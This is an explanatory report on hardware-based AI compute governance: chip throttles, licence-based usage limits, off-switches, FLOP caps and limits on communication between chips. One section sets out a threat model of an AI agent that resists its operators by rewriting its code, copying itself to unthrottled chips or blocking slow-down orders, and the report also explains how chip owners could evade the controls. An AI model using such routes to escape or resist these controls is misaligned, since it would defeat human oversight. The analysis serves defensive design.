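Most of their controls act on the chip's memory rather than its arithmetic units. An Nvidia AI chip has many cores, which do the calculations. Each core has a small, very fast store called shared memory. All the cores also use a larger store on the chip, the L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores do not have to fetch it from the slower main memory. Limiting the data that reaches the cores slows them as effectively as disabling them, and requires fewer design changes.

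They tested ten possible controls and recommend four:

- **L2 size.** The control stops the chip from putting new data in some of the cache's slots, so less data stays close to the cores.
- **L2 latency.** The control holds each request to the cache for a set number of extra clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
- **L2 bandwidth.** The cache may send only one response in a set number of cycles.
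- **Shared memory access.** Each core's shared memory has 32 sections that it can normally use at the same time, and the control lowers that number, for example to four.

Ma and Forzani measured the effect with AccelSim, a program that simulates an Nvidia chip cycle by cycle. They modelled the A100, the H100's predecessor, and ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of the time when three models answer questions: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They then cut each resource to one-eighth, or made the delay eight times as long. The table shows how much performance the chip lost. A loss of 80 per cent means the work took five times as long.

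| Control | Reading a prompt | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% |

The two columns differ because reading a prompt and writing an answer use the chip differently. When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together and uses each piece of data many times. With a smaller cache, the chip repeatedly discards data it still needs and fetches them again from main memory. Longer delays matter little, because a core has many other calculations to do while it waits for a piece of data.

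The reverse is true for writing. The chip uses each weight only a few times, so keeping data in the cache helps little and shrinking the cache barely slows it. The chip also has few other calculations to do while it waits for data, so any extra delay adds directly to the time the answer takes. The bandwidth of the main memory matters too, as in the comparison of the H20 with the H100. Cutting this bandwidth to one-eighth slowed writing by 51 per cent and reading by 34 per cent.

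An authority could in principle use this difference to slow only one stage. But the operator can partly determine which control works by changing how many tokens the chip processes together. Ma and Forzani varied this number from 128 to 4,096. The delay control worked well on small batches and the others worked well on large ones, with the switch occurring somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator who faced only the delay control could escape much of its effect by grouping more users' requests together, so an authority would probably have to apply several controls at once.

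Two controls that each halve a chip's speed would together cut it to a quarter if they acted independently. Most pairs slow the chip less than that, because once one resource is the bottleneck, cutting another makes less difference. A few pairs slow it more. When the chip is reading a prompt, for example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory has a larger effect.

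The circuits for these controls need few transistors. Ma and Forzani count the flip-flops, which each store one bit. Limiting the cache's size takes 5,120 flip-flops, limiting its bandwidth takes 10,400 and adding delay takes 10,680. The shared memory control needs none. At about 30 transistors each, the 26,200 flip-flops for all four controls come to roughly 0.0015 per cent of the A100's 54 billion transistors.

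The controls also act quickly. The chip can switch level in a single clock cycle, though its performance takes longer to settle. When the chip is reading a prompt, settling takes about 5,000 cycles for shared memory access, up to 7,000 for L2 bandwidth and about 80,000 for L2 size. L2 size takes longest because old data stay in the closed slots until new data replace them. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times too long. Ma and Forzani give no settling time for the delay control, because its effect shows up mainly as a long tail at the end of each calculation.

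The controls slowed six programs from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion much less than they slowed the language models, except that limiting shared memory access also slowed a physics simulation. Disabling cores slowed nearly every program.

These results all come from simulated inference on a chip design from 2020. Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer chips, which have the same basic memory structure. They did not simulate training, but training, like reading a prompt, processes thousands of tokens at once, so the controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow training too. Nobody has yet shown by how much, or built the circuits into a real chip.

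### When the AI model is the adversary

Export thresholds are meant to restrain companies and governments. Ma and Forzani also consider an AI model that works against the people running it. Their threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker can do) includes an AI agent with wide access to the host computer. The agent can execute code, rewrite the programs that run its own calculations and interact with the operating system. A hostile person may also have physical access to the chip.

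Ma and Forzani assume that neither the model nor the person can alter the circuits and that no software can see or change the controls, so the model cannot switch the limit off. It could still try to rewrite its programs to need less of the scarce resource, but they argue that it would gain little because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware. They did not ask a model to find a way around the limit. If the model switched to a smaller one to regain speed, they would count the limit as successful, because the smaller model would be less capable.

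The assumption about the circuits is much safer against a model than against a government. A model confined to software cannot cut into a chip, but a government that owns thousands of chips can give some to a laboratory to cut open.

A slowed model can still finish its work. An agent that loses 80 per cent of its speed needs 50 minutes for a ten-minute task, which gives people time to investigate. By the formula for total FLOP, five chips slowed this much do the work of one at full speed. A model that could copy itself to other chips would therefore make up the loss, unless those chips had the same controls and somebody activated them.

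Something else also has to detect the danger, a problem Ma and Forzani leave to others. They mention two possibilities, a circuit on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour, which would require a much better understanding of how models work, and a signed order from a trusted authority. Checking the signature would probably take longer than applying the limit, and noticing the danger could take longer still, so 57 microseconds is a poor estimate of the whole system's response time.

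A model or a hostile owner that cannot forge the signature on an outside order may still be able to block an order to slow down, and a chip that runs at full speed by default would then keep running at full speed. The designer can instead make the chip slow down unless it keeps receiving permission. Blocking messages would then gain the attacker nothing, but a network fault could slow an honest user's chips.

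## Limits on how much a chip computes in total

If a chip needs regular permission to run at full speed, each permission can also be limited to a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a limit into a meter that counts the chip's work, an operating licence that authorises a certain amount of it, and an action that stops or slows the chip once it has done that amount. They take this division from a 2024 study by Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND, an American research organisation. A chip's usage allowance is the amount of work it may still do. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip checks each licence itself and the licence can arrive by any route, even on a memory stick.

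### The meter, the licence and the cut-off

A meter can measure arithmetic operations, data read from memory, data exchanged with other chips, energy or clock cycles. The owner can reset the counters that AI chips already have, so a limit would need secure meters that reset only when the chip receives a valid licence.

Some counts must also survive a loss of power, or the owner could erase them by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the count in faster memory and copying it to flash about once an hour. A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, would power one last copy if the electricity failed.

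Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose to count clock cycles because every chip has a clock and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Cycle counts track running time more closely than computation. An H100 can perform about 540,000 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but the meter would count one cycle in either case. It would also count cycles when the arithmetic units were idle.

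The licence in this design is a small file that lists the number of cycles it allows, the chip it is for and its own serial number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last a little over six days. In the earlier example of 29,000 H100s performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, each chip would need about 16 licences.

When the allowance reaches zero, the chip can stop completely, run slowly or lose one function, such as fast access to memory. In Petrie's version, the chip stops all computation until it receives a new licence. Leaving the chip a little speed helps an owner whose licence is late, but it also lets owners of many chips do a lot of computing without a licence. If unlicensed chips kept 1 per cent of their speed, 100,000 of them would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

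### One licence, step by step

The exchange between chip and regulator is easiest to follow in a later design, which Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out as a cycle:

1. The circuit that controls the chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number 128 bits long. Cryptographers call this a nonce, a number for use only once.
2. The owner passes the number to the authoriser, which is whoever has the power to issue licences.
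3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key, which it keeps secret.
4. The circuit checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the chip. A public key can check signatures but cannot produce them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still cannot forge a licence.
5. If the signature is valid and the licence matches the random number, the allowance rises by a set amount.
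6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the circuit blocks further work, and the owner needs a licence for a new random number.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, because the next request contains a different number. Petrie's firmware design uses serial numbers instead. The chip records the highest number it has accepted and rejects any licence whose number is not higher.

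Serial numbers let the authoriser issue licences before the chip needs them, and the chip does not have to send anything out. But an owner can save up unused licences and keep the chip running for months after the authoriser stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for attestation, a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old ones. Alternatively, a secure clock on the chip would allow each licence to have an expiry date.

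With random numbers, the authoriser cannot sign a licence until the chip has requested it, which makes licences harder to stockpile. But data must then leave the data centre, and some operators isolate their chips from outside networks to protect their models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests bringing licences into such sites through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode that lets licences in cannot carry random numbers out, so the operator would need another route for those.

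An authoriser halts chips by declining to renew their licences, so the size of each licence determines how quickly the chips stop. A chip with three months of allowance left can run for three more months. If licences last only a few hours, a broken connection to the authoriser could interrupt legitimate work, so Petrie's later paper suggests making them valid for days.

### Three places to put the check

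The published designs differ mainly in which part of the hardware checks the licence.

| Design | What checks the licence | What it counts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip's existing firmware | Clock cycles | A firmware update |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor beside the chip | Operations, data transfers or other activity, depending on the rule | A new processor and a sealed enclosure |
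| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | The operations that each circuit controls | A new chip design |

Firmware licensing is the quickest to build because it reuses security features that the H100 already appears to have. Petrie expects it to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021. Those restrictions had to recognise a particular kind of program, whereas a licence check treats all programs alike.

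The main practical difficulty is the memory in which the chip records used licences. Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses for this. If it has 100 and blows one for each licence, six-day licences would use them up in less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. Larger licences delay any emergency halt, and the owner loses more whenever a chip loses power, because this design does not save the unused part of the current licence.

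A chip without suitable memory could request a fresh authorisation each time it starts, using a random number as in the later design. Petrie notes that this complicates the system.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a design that puts one or more AI chips in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through a component they call an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read and control. This arrangement does not require trusting everything inside the AI chip, and it could work with chips from different manufacturers.

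The guarantee processor can estimate how much the chip computes from the chip's counters, the instructions the chip receives or its power use. It can also repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 cores in a Blackwell chip.

Such a processor could also enforce rules other than licensing. An authorised party could change the rules after the sale by issuing a signed update, and could use licences to make owners install it. Each licence would state the oldest version of the rules it works with, so an owner who ignored the update would eventually be unable to run the chip.

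The flexibility reduces performance somewhat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the interlock encrypts everything it sends, encrypting the traffic on all of an H100's in-server links would take about 3 per cent as much computation as the chip itself can do, and encrypting the traffic on its slower connection to the rest of the network would take about 0.5 per cent. These estimates exclude the work of checking rules and any delay to the data. Ansari regards the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor as an open engineering question.

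Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an outside developer to add an interlock. The card already handles the traffic between servers, often encrypts it, and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip. A guarantee processor built into the AI chip would have better access to the chip's activity, but only the chip's designer could put it there.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

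A single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the AI chip. Each has its own random number generator, licence check and allowance. Each also performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as addition or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. A block without a licence stops doing its task, which makes the chip's results wrong.

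To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack because the attacker needs only one success.

The blocks take up little space. The largest part of each is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

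Petrie also calculates the chance that a block will produce a random number for which an old licence exists. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years, about 36 trillion licences will accumulate. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so the chance of a match is about one in 10²⁵. The footnote with this calculation mistakenly gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make only 3.65 trillion licences, but the chance of a match is tiny either way.

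The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each with a 16-byte random number, would send 160 kilobytes. For a million such chips, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 licences per second on average. Every block keeps its own count and some parts of a chip are used more than others, so the owner would also have to renew before the busiest block ran out.

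Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw does not unlock the whole chip. Some blocks could replace the random number generator with a permanent identity number combined with a count of past licences. Others could work without cryptography if the manufacturer stored 10,000 secret bits in each block and gave the authoriser a copy. For each licence, the block would request the bits at 50 positions, and the authoriser would send them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the secret.

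In Ansari's comparison, the enclosed guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, while the security blocks are more secure because there are many of them, but no single protective boundary surrounds them all. Ansari also considers a cheaper option, adapting the performance counters that chips already have. This might suit domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies, but it is the weakest of these options against a hostile owner, who can reach the counters through firmware.

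### Why a chip's allowance is not a cap on a training run

All these designs can limit what one chip computes, but laws and proposed treaties set thresholds for the total computation a developer uses on one model, and a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lets an H100 perform at most about 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations on 16-bit numbers, which is far below any legal threshold. But 185,000 H100s, each with one such licence, could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations within a week.

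A regulator could try to solve this with a small lifetime allowance for each chip. To ensure that 100,000 chips could never perform more than 10²⁶ operations together, each would have to stop permanently after 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation would reach that limit in about 29 days. The rule would also disable chips used only to answer users' questions. A developer with 200,000 chips could still perform twice the permitted total.

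The authoriser therefore has to know what the chips are doing together. It could ask for evidence, such as records of the programs that ran, before it renews a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining firmware licences with such records. The licence would then be a way to enforce an inspection, and the limit on training would work only as well as the inspection did.

Records that list only chips and hours are easy to falsify. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80 per cent of a data centre serves users and 20 per cent trains models, when the whole site is working on one training run. A developer could also describe stages of one long run as separate projects. Both deceptions are possible even when every chip has a valid licence and every meter is accurate.

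### Adding up the work of many chips

To cap a training run, the hardware has to follow the data from chip to chip and add up all the computation that went into it. A full record of every calculation would be unwieldy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of records per second, which comes to about 8.6 petabytes for 100,000 chips over 100 days. They propose keeping a running total instead.

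A simple total counts some operations twice when data moves back and forth between chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000 attached. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

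1. Every chip switches off and on again before the run, which clears its memory. Its interlock takes a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations its own chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole list of chips and counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

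In the example, A's list would show 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total. The method counts all work that could have influenced the result, whether or not it did, so an unrelated experiment would count towards the run if it used the same chips after the last restart. The method does not count work that leads to no message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

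Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list for a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider that small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. Still, each transfer of the list would occupy an H100's network link for about 0.6 milliseconds, which could add up in the parts of training where chips exchange many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

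Data from outside is harder to handle, because a developer could train up to the limit, save the weights, restart the chips and load the weights as if they were ordinary training data. The count would then go back to zero. An honest developer could keep the old count attached to the weights in a signed certificate, but the system also has to deal with developers who leave the certificate out.

One answer is to have an auditor inspect incoming data and publish its hash, a short digital fingerprint. The interlock would then accept only data with a matching hash. Another is to delay all new data. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10²⁶ operations with a delay of three months. To reach 10²⁷, a developer would need ten runs, each starting from the weights of the one before. They put the total delay at 30 months or more, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the total would be 27 months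 plus the time spent computing.

A delay of months would also hold up legitimate new data, unless an auditor could approve it sooner. Small amounts could enter freely as long as the interlock tallied them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which would be far too much to count as a small amount.

A developer might instead run parts of a job at the same time in separate clusters, each below the cap, and pass results between them. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds' delay on incoming data could slow the job down. Training methods that rarely exchange results between clusters would lose much less time.

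### Tamper-proof FLOP caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes what it calls a tamper-proof FLOP cap, which would use this kind of counting to enforce an international limit on the number of operations in a training run. An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set the limit and certify the hardware. The hardware would automatically stop a run as it approached the limit.

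Its preferred version follows an earlier FlexHEG proposal. Secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, such as a gradient or a portion of the weights, recording how much computation produced it. Anyone checking the finished model can trace the receipts back to the random weights that training started from and add up the operations. Inspectors could also examine the receipts after a run and visit large data centres.

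The ceiling would have to fall over time as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation. The paper proposes that experts revise it regularly using a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an older one's results with a tenth of the computation, they could lower the ceiling. A count built permanently into a chip would be of little use, so the cap has to be adjustable.

The proposal depends on hardware that it describes as "not yet available". It rates FLOP caps as difficult to implement, estimates that they need several years of research, as FlexHEG does, and lists their reliance on FlexHEG as a disadvantage. This is in tension with the abstract's argument that credible mechanisms for a global pause already exist. The paper expects firmware licensing and limits on the connections between chips to need a year or less of research. Firmware licensing can stop individual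 chips but cannot identify which of them are working on the same model. Connection limits would restrict the size of a cluster, but developers could partly get round them by spreading training over several clusters.

A developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay below the cap. Receipts would make this detectable as long as they stayed attached to the data that moved between the pieces, but they would fail if the developer could bring in results from another cluster as if they were new data. A FLOP cap therefore needs the audits or delays that Petrie and Aarne describe, or a limit on how chips connect.

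### What has reached the prototype stage

Many of the parts needed for such a limit are already on sale. The H100 has counters and signed firmware, and Intel has sold processors that check licences. IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic processors in enclosures that respond to tampering. An AI chip would need a different enclosure, because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

Nobody appears to have published a working version of any complete design. Ansari's April 2026 review cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. It tests one way of gathering evidence about a workload, which is much less than a guarantee processor that controls a chip's data from inside a sealed enclosure.

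The embedded off-switch and the method for adding up operations across a cluster exist only as designs on paper. Firmware licensing may be closest to a demonstration. Petrie estimates that a first version would take three months to build, so a chip manufacturer could have built one privately since Ansari's review.

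## Limits on communication between chips

A cap on total computation fails if a developer can split a training run among several clusters and pass the results between them unnoticed. A limit on communication slows that transfer, without requiring the hardware to count operations or identify which chips are training the same model. The limit relies on the fact that chips exchange far more data during ordinary training than when answering questions in text.

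### How much data training moves

After each training step, every copy of the model must combine its updates with those of the other copies. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes per value, one set of updates is 140 gigabytes. In a common method called ring all-reduce, each copy passes pieces of its updates to the next copy in a ring. On the first lap, each copy adds its own values to the pieces it receives. On the second lap, the finished totals are passed around to every copy. Each copy therefore sends about 280 gigabytes and receives the same amount at the same time.

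| Speed of the copy's link | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|
| 50 GB/s (an H100's network link) | 5.6 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 280 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | about 6 hours |

These times assume that a copy has a single link. A real copy of this size occupies several chips, and eight H100s, each using its own network link, could finish in 0.7 seconds. Developers also reduce the delay by sending updates while the chips are still calculating, but this helps little when the exchange takes much longer than the calculation. If a step's arithmetic takes 20 seconds and the exchange takes 280, the chips are idle more than 90 per cent of the time.

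Giving each copy its own share of the data is called data parallelism. Developers combine it with other ways of dividing the work. *In-Network Collective Operations* (2026) defines two of them. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips.

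*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes how traffic differs between these methods. Tensor parallelism is so sensitive to delay that developers normally keep it within a pod. In pipeline parallelism, neighbouring stages pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. In expert parallelism, any chip may have to send data to any other, depending on which experts each token needs. A limit has to make all of these methods impractical between pods, because a developer trying to get round it will choose the one that needs the least bandwidth.

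### What the limit should allow

The limit is meant to let small groups of chips work at full speed, so companies can run finished models and researchers can experiment, while making very large clusters useless for training. A pod of 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 63 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. It would need about 23 days to perform 10²³, so the limit would not hinder ordinary research or small, specialised models such as AlphaFold 2.

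*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates how much traffic differs between training and inference. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100s. Each pod held one copy of the model and completed a step in 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, a set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes, so each pod had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.

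A pod that only answers questions exchanges text with the outside world. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod could read about 40,000 tokens of prompts per second, or 85 kilobytes per second. It writes more slowly than it reads, so its answers need less bandwidth. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as reading prompts does.

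Low-communication training greatly narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. A pod would then need about 13 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of the 100 Mbit/s line in the table. That is still 150 times what inference needs. Only as an illustration, they suggest limiting each pod to 1 Mbit/s (125 kilobytes per second), which would slow even low-communication training about a hundredfold.

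They also checked whether a developer could use a pipeline instead, with 128 pods each holding different layers. If the model represented each token between layers with only 5,000 numbers, far fewer than Llama's 16,384, and each number took two bytes, a 1 Mbit/s link would carry 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, still far below the about 2.6 million tokens per second at which Meta trained Llama.

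A limit this strict also slows ordinary operations. Loading the Llama weights into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. But that connection could also carry a full set of updates. A developer could train a copy of the model on each pod separately for two days, about 28,000 steps at Llama's pace, and merge the results when the connection opened. This might work badly, since the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite left at most 500 steps between exchanges. A safer design would let data into the pods but not out while the fast connection was open, so that pods could not use it to send updates for merging.

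Generating pictures and video takes far more bandwidth than generating text. Scher and Thiergart concede that a limit suited to text might prevent pods from generating pictures and video, and suggest leaving that work to a few pods under closer supervision.

Scher and Thiergart's own version puts the restriction in the data centre's network equipment, so it is not a hardware limit in the sense used here. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody had changed the equipment. They also suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training. The advantage of this version is that governments could apply it to chips already in use, which Scher and Thiergart think would take less than two years. That makes a treaty easier to join, but also easier to leave, because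 the operator could quickly undo the limit by replacing the equipment.

### The 1 GB/s proposal

Ansari describes a better-known but much looser limit, a proposal to hold communication outside an authorised pod below 1 GB/s. Ansari traces the proposal through the CNAS report to a US Commerce Department request for comment, which appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CNAS took the request as a sign of official interest in building governance into chips.

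The effect of a 1 GB/s limit depends on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod. If each of 128 chips may send 1 GB/s, the pod can send 128 GB/s, nearly the 131 GB/s that Llama's training required. The limit would then slow Llama's training by a factor of two or three at most. If all 128 chips share 1 GB/s, a single exchange takes more than 13 minutes instead of about six seconds, and ordinary training becomes impractical. Even the shared limit would have to be about 76 times tighter to restrict the low-communication training that Scher and Thiergart assume.

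### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build such a limit into the chips. In one, called a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles a pod of chips and authorises them to exchange data quickly only with each other. Connections outside the pod are slow. The chips test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. This idea and the three-part usage limit both come from the RAND study by Kulp and others.

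With an adjustable cap, the chips have no permanent partners. Two chips check each other's cryptographic identity before they exchange data, and each chip accepts no more than an authorised number of partners. A regulator could raise this number for a company with permission to train a large model and lower it afterwards. Chips check the current cap from time to time and close connections if it has fallen. The owner could block the message that lowers the cap, so a high cap would have to expire, like an operating licence.

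The cap also has to apply to the whole connected group of chips. A rule that limited each chip to eight partners would leave the size of the cluster unlimited. In ring all-reduce, for example, each chip sends data to one neighbour and receives data from another, so it needs only two partners however large the ring is. To enforce a cap on the group, every chip must keep a record of which group it belongs to and reject connections to a second one.

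A fixed set is simpler to secure because nobody needs the power to change it after the sale, but this also means it can't be adapted as pods keep growing. An adjustable cap can follow changes in the technology, but attackers can also target the mechanism that raises it. O'Gara and colleagues list secure adjustment after manufacture as an unsolved problem.

### Enforcing the limit with encryption

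Some component of the cluster has to identify which chips belong together. The operator's management software already has a map of the whole network, but the operator controls that software. Network cards and switches are harder to tamper with, but they receive information only about the devices directly attached to them.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that a chip sends to other chips and controlling who gets the keys. A design of this kind could work as follows:

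1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a signed certificate of its identity.
2. When two chips connect, they check each other's certificates and confirm that both belong to the same authorised group.
3. If they do, they agree on a shared key and encrypt all the data that passes between them.
4. A chip outside the group may still receive the data, but without the key it cannot read them.

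With a fixed set, the manufacturer would choose which chips are in the group once. With an adjustable cap, the regulator would sign a new list whenever it changed the permission. Neither design relies on the switches and cables, which the owner could replace.

The H100 already has some of the necessary hardware, in the form of circuits that encrypt data passing between the chip and its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues think similar circuits would be needed for NVLink, Nvidia's fast in-server link. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to add them, because encryption also protects a company's model weights from anyone who taps the links. Without such circuits, chips could challenge one another at random intervals to prove their identity, but this is less secure.

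The host computer leaves a serious gap in these limits, because a chip has to deliver its results to the host in readable form, and the host can forward them to chips in another pod. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to this connection, but that would do little against data parallelism, which involves a few large transfers rather than many urgent ones. Limiting the connection's bandwidth would be more effective, but it would also damage inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fetching stored conversation data from the host's memory can use tens of gigabytes per second. A secure design would probably have to put the host inside the enclosure with the chips and limit the host's connection to the outside.

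The owner may also need to break only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could carry the averaged gradients between pods. One H100 in each 128-chip pod, using its normal 50 GB/s network link, could send Llama's 810 gigabytes of gradients in about 16 seconds. A training step would take roughly three times as long as before, but the owner would have broken fewer than 1 per cent of the chips. To escape operating licences, by contrast, the owner would have to break every chip it wanted to use.

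### Failures, network layouts and other users

Large clusters need frequent repairs. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours, and attributes 35 of them to network switches and cables. A switch or cable is easy to replace if the chips do the encryption, but a failed chip in a fixed set is harder to replace because the other chips in the set will reject a new one. The manufacturer could include spare chips in each pod or authorise replacements later, but an owner could falsely report working chips as broken to get replacements. To prevent this, whoever authorises the replacement would need to see the old chip destroyed or be able to cancel its identity.

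Networks also differ from one data centre to another. DeepSeek, for example, built eight separate networks for its training cluster and connected each of the eight chips in a server to a different network. Each switch therefore handles traffic from only one chip per server, so a limit enforced by switches could be based on a serious undercount of the chips working together. Encryption on the chips avoids this problem, but all manufacturers whose chips share a cluster would have to use compatible identities.

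Inference may need bigger pods than a regulator expects. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs its models on groups of 32 chips for reading prompts and 144 for writing answers. The larger group would not fit in a 128-chip pod. DeepSeek could run its models somewhat less efficiently on smaller groups, but spreading one group over two pods would be very slow. Zhao and colleagues calculate that network links of 50 GB/s allow at most 67 tokens per second for each user when the experts are on different chips. By the same formula, links of 1 GB/s would allow about 1.4. With links of 900 GB/s the theoretical maximum is about 1,200, so inference alone gives companies a strong reason to keep making links faster.

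The right size for a pod therefore changes with the hardware. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) argues for defining the fast inner network by how many chips can maintain the required bandwidth without too much delay, rather than by a fixed number of chips. A regulator's limit on the number of chips in a pod would likewise loosen with each generation unless it also took chip speed into account. Replacing the H100s in a 128-chip pod with B200s would cut the time for 10²⁶ operations from 63 years to less than 28.

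Some scientific computing needs many chips with fast links, just as AI training does. A large weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks, gives each block to a chip, and has neighbouring chips exchange the values at the edges at every time step. An adjustable cap could let a weather centre connect more chips than an ordinary customer, but somebody would then have to check that the centre did not use them to train a model. A fixed set allows no such exception, so the manufacturer would have to sell scientific users a different product, which AI developers would want to buy.

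### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

The United States has already tried a mild limit on communication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created export-control entry 3A090. Its first version covered chips that exceeded a threshold for arithmetic speed and could also exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the entry included chips that were "programmable to have" such a rate. A manufacturer therefore could not escape it with a slower setting that the buyer could change back.

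Because the controls applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without slowing the arithmetic. It sold China modified versions of the A100 and H100, called the A800 and H800. A chart in Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* shows the A100 and A800 with the same processing performance. Zhao and colleagues report that the H800's in-server links run at 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 900 for the H100, and that Nvidia also reduced the H800's double-precision performance.

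DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, call the reduced bandwidth a challenge and describe how the company designed both the model and the training around it:

- **No tensor parallelism in training.** The slower in-server links made it inefficient, so DeepSeek relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead.
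- **Overlapping.** The chips sent data for one part of the work while they calculated another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that this could completely hide the time spent on both pipeline and expert traffic.
- **Smaller messages.** DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format, which halved that traffic compared with 16 bits.
- **Restricted routing.** Each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over eight servers. The model could choose experts in at most four servers for any token. A chip sent one copy to each of those servers over the network, and the faster in-server links passed it on to the right chips.

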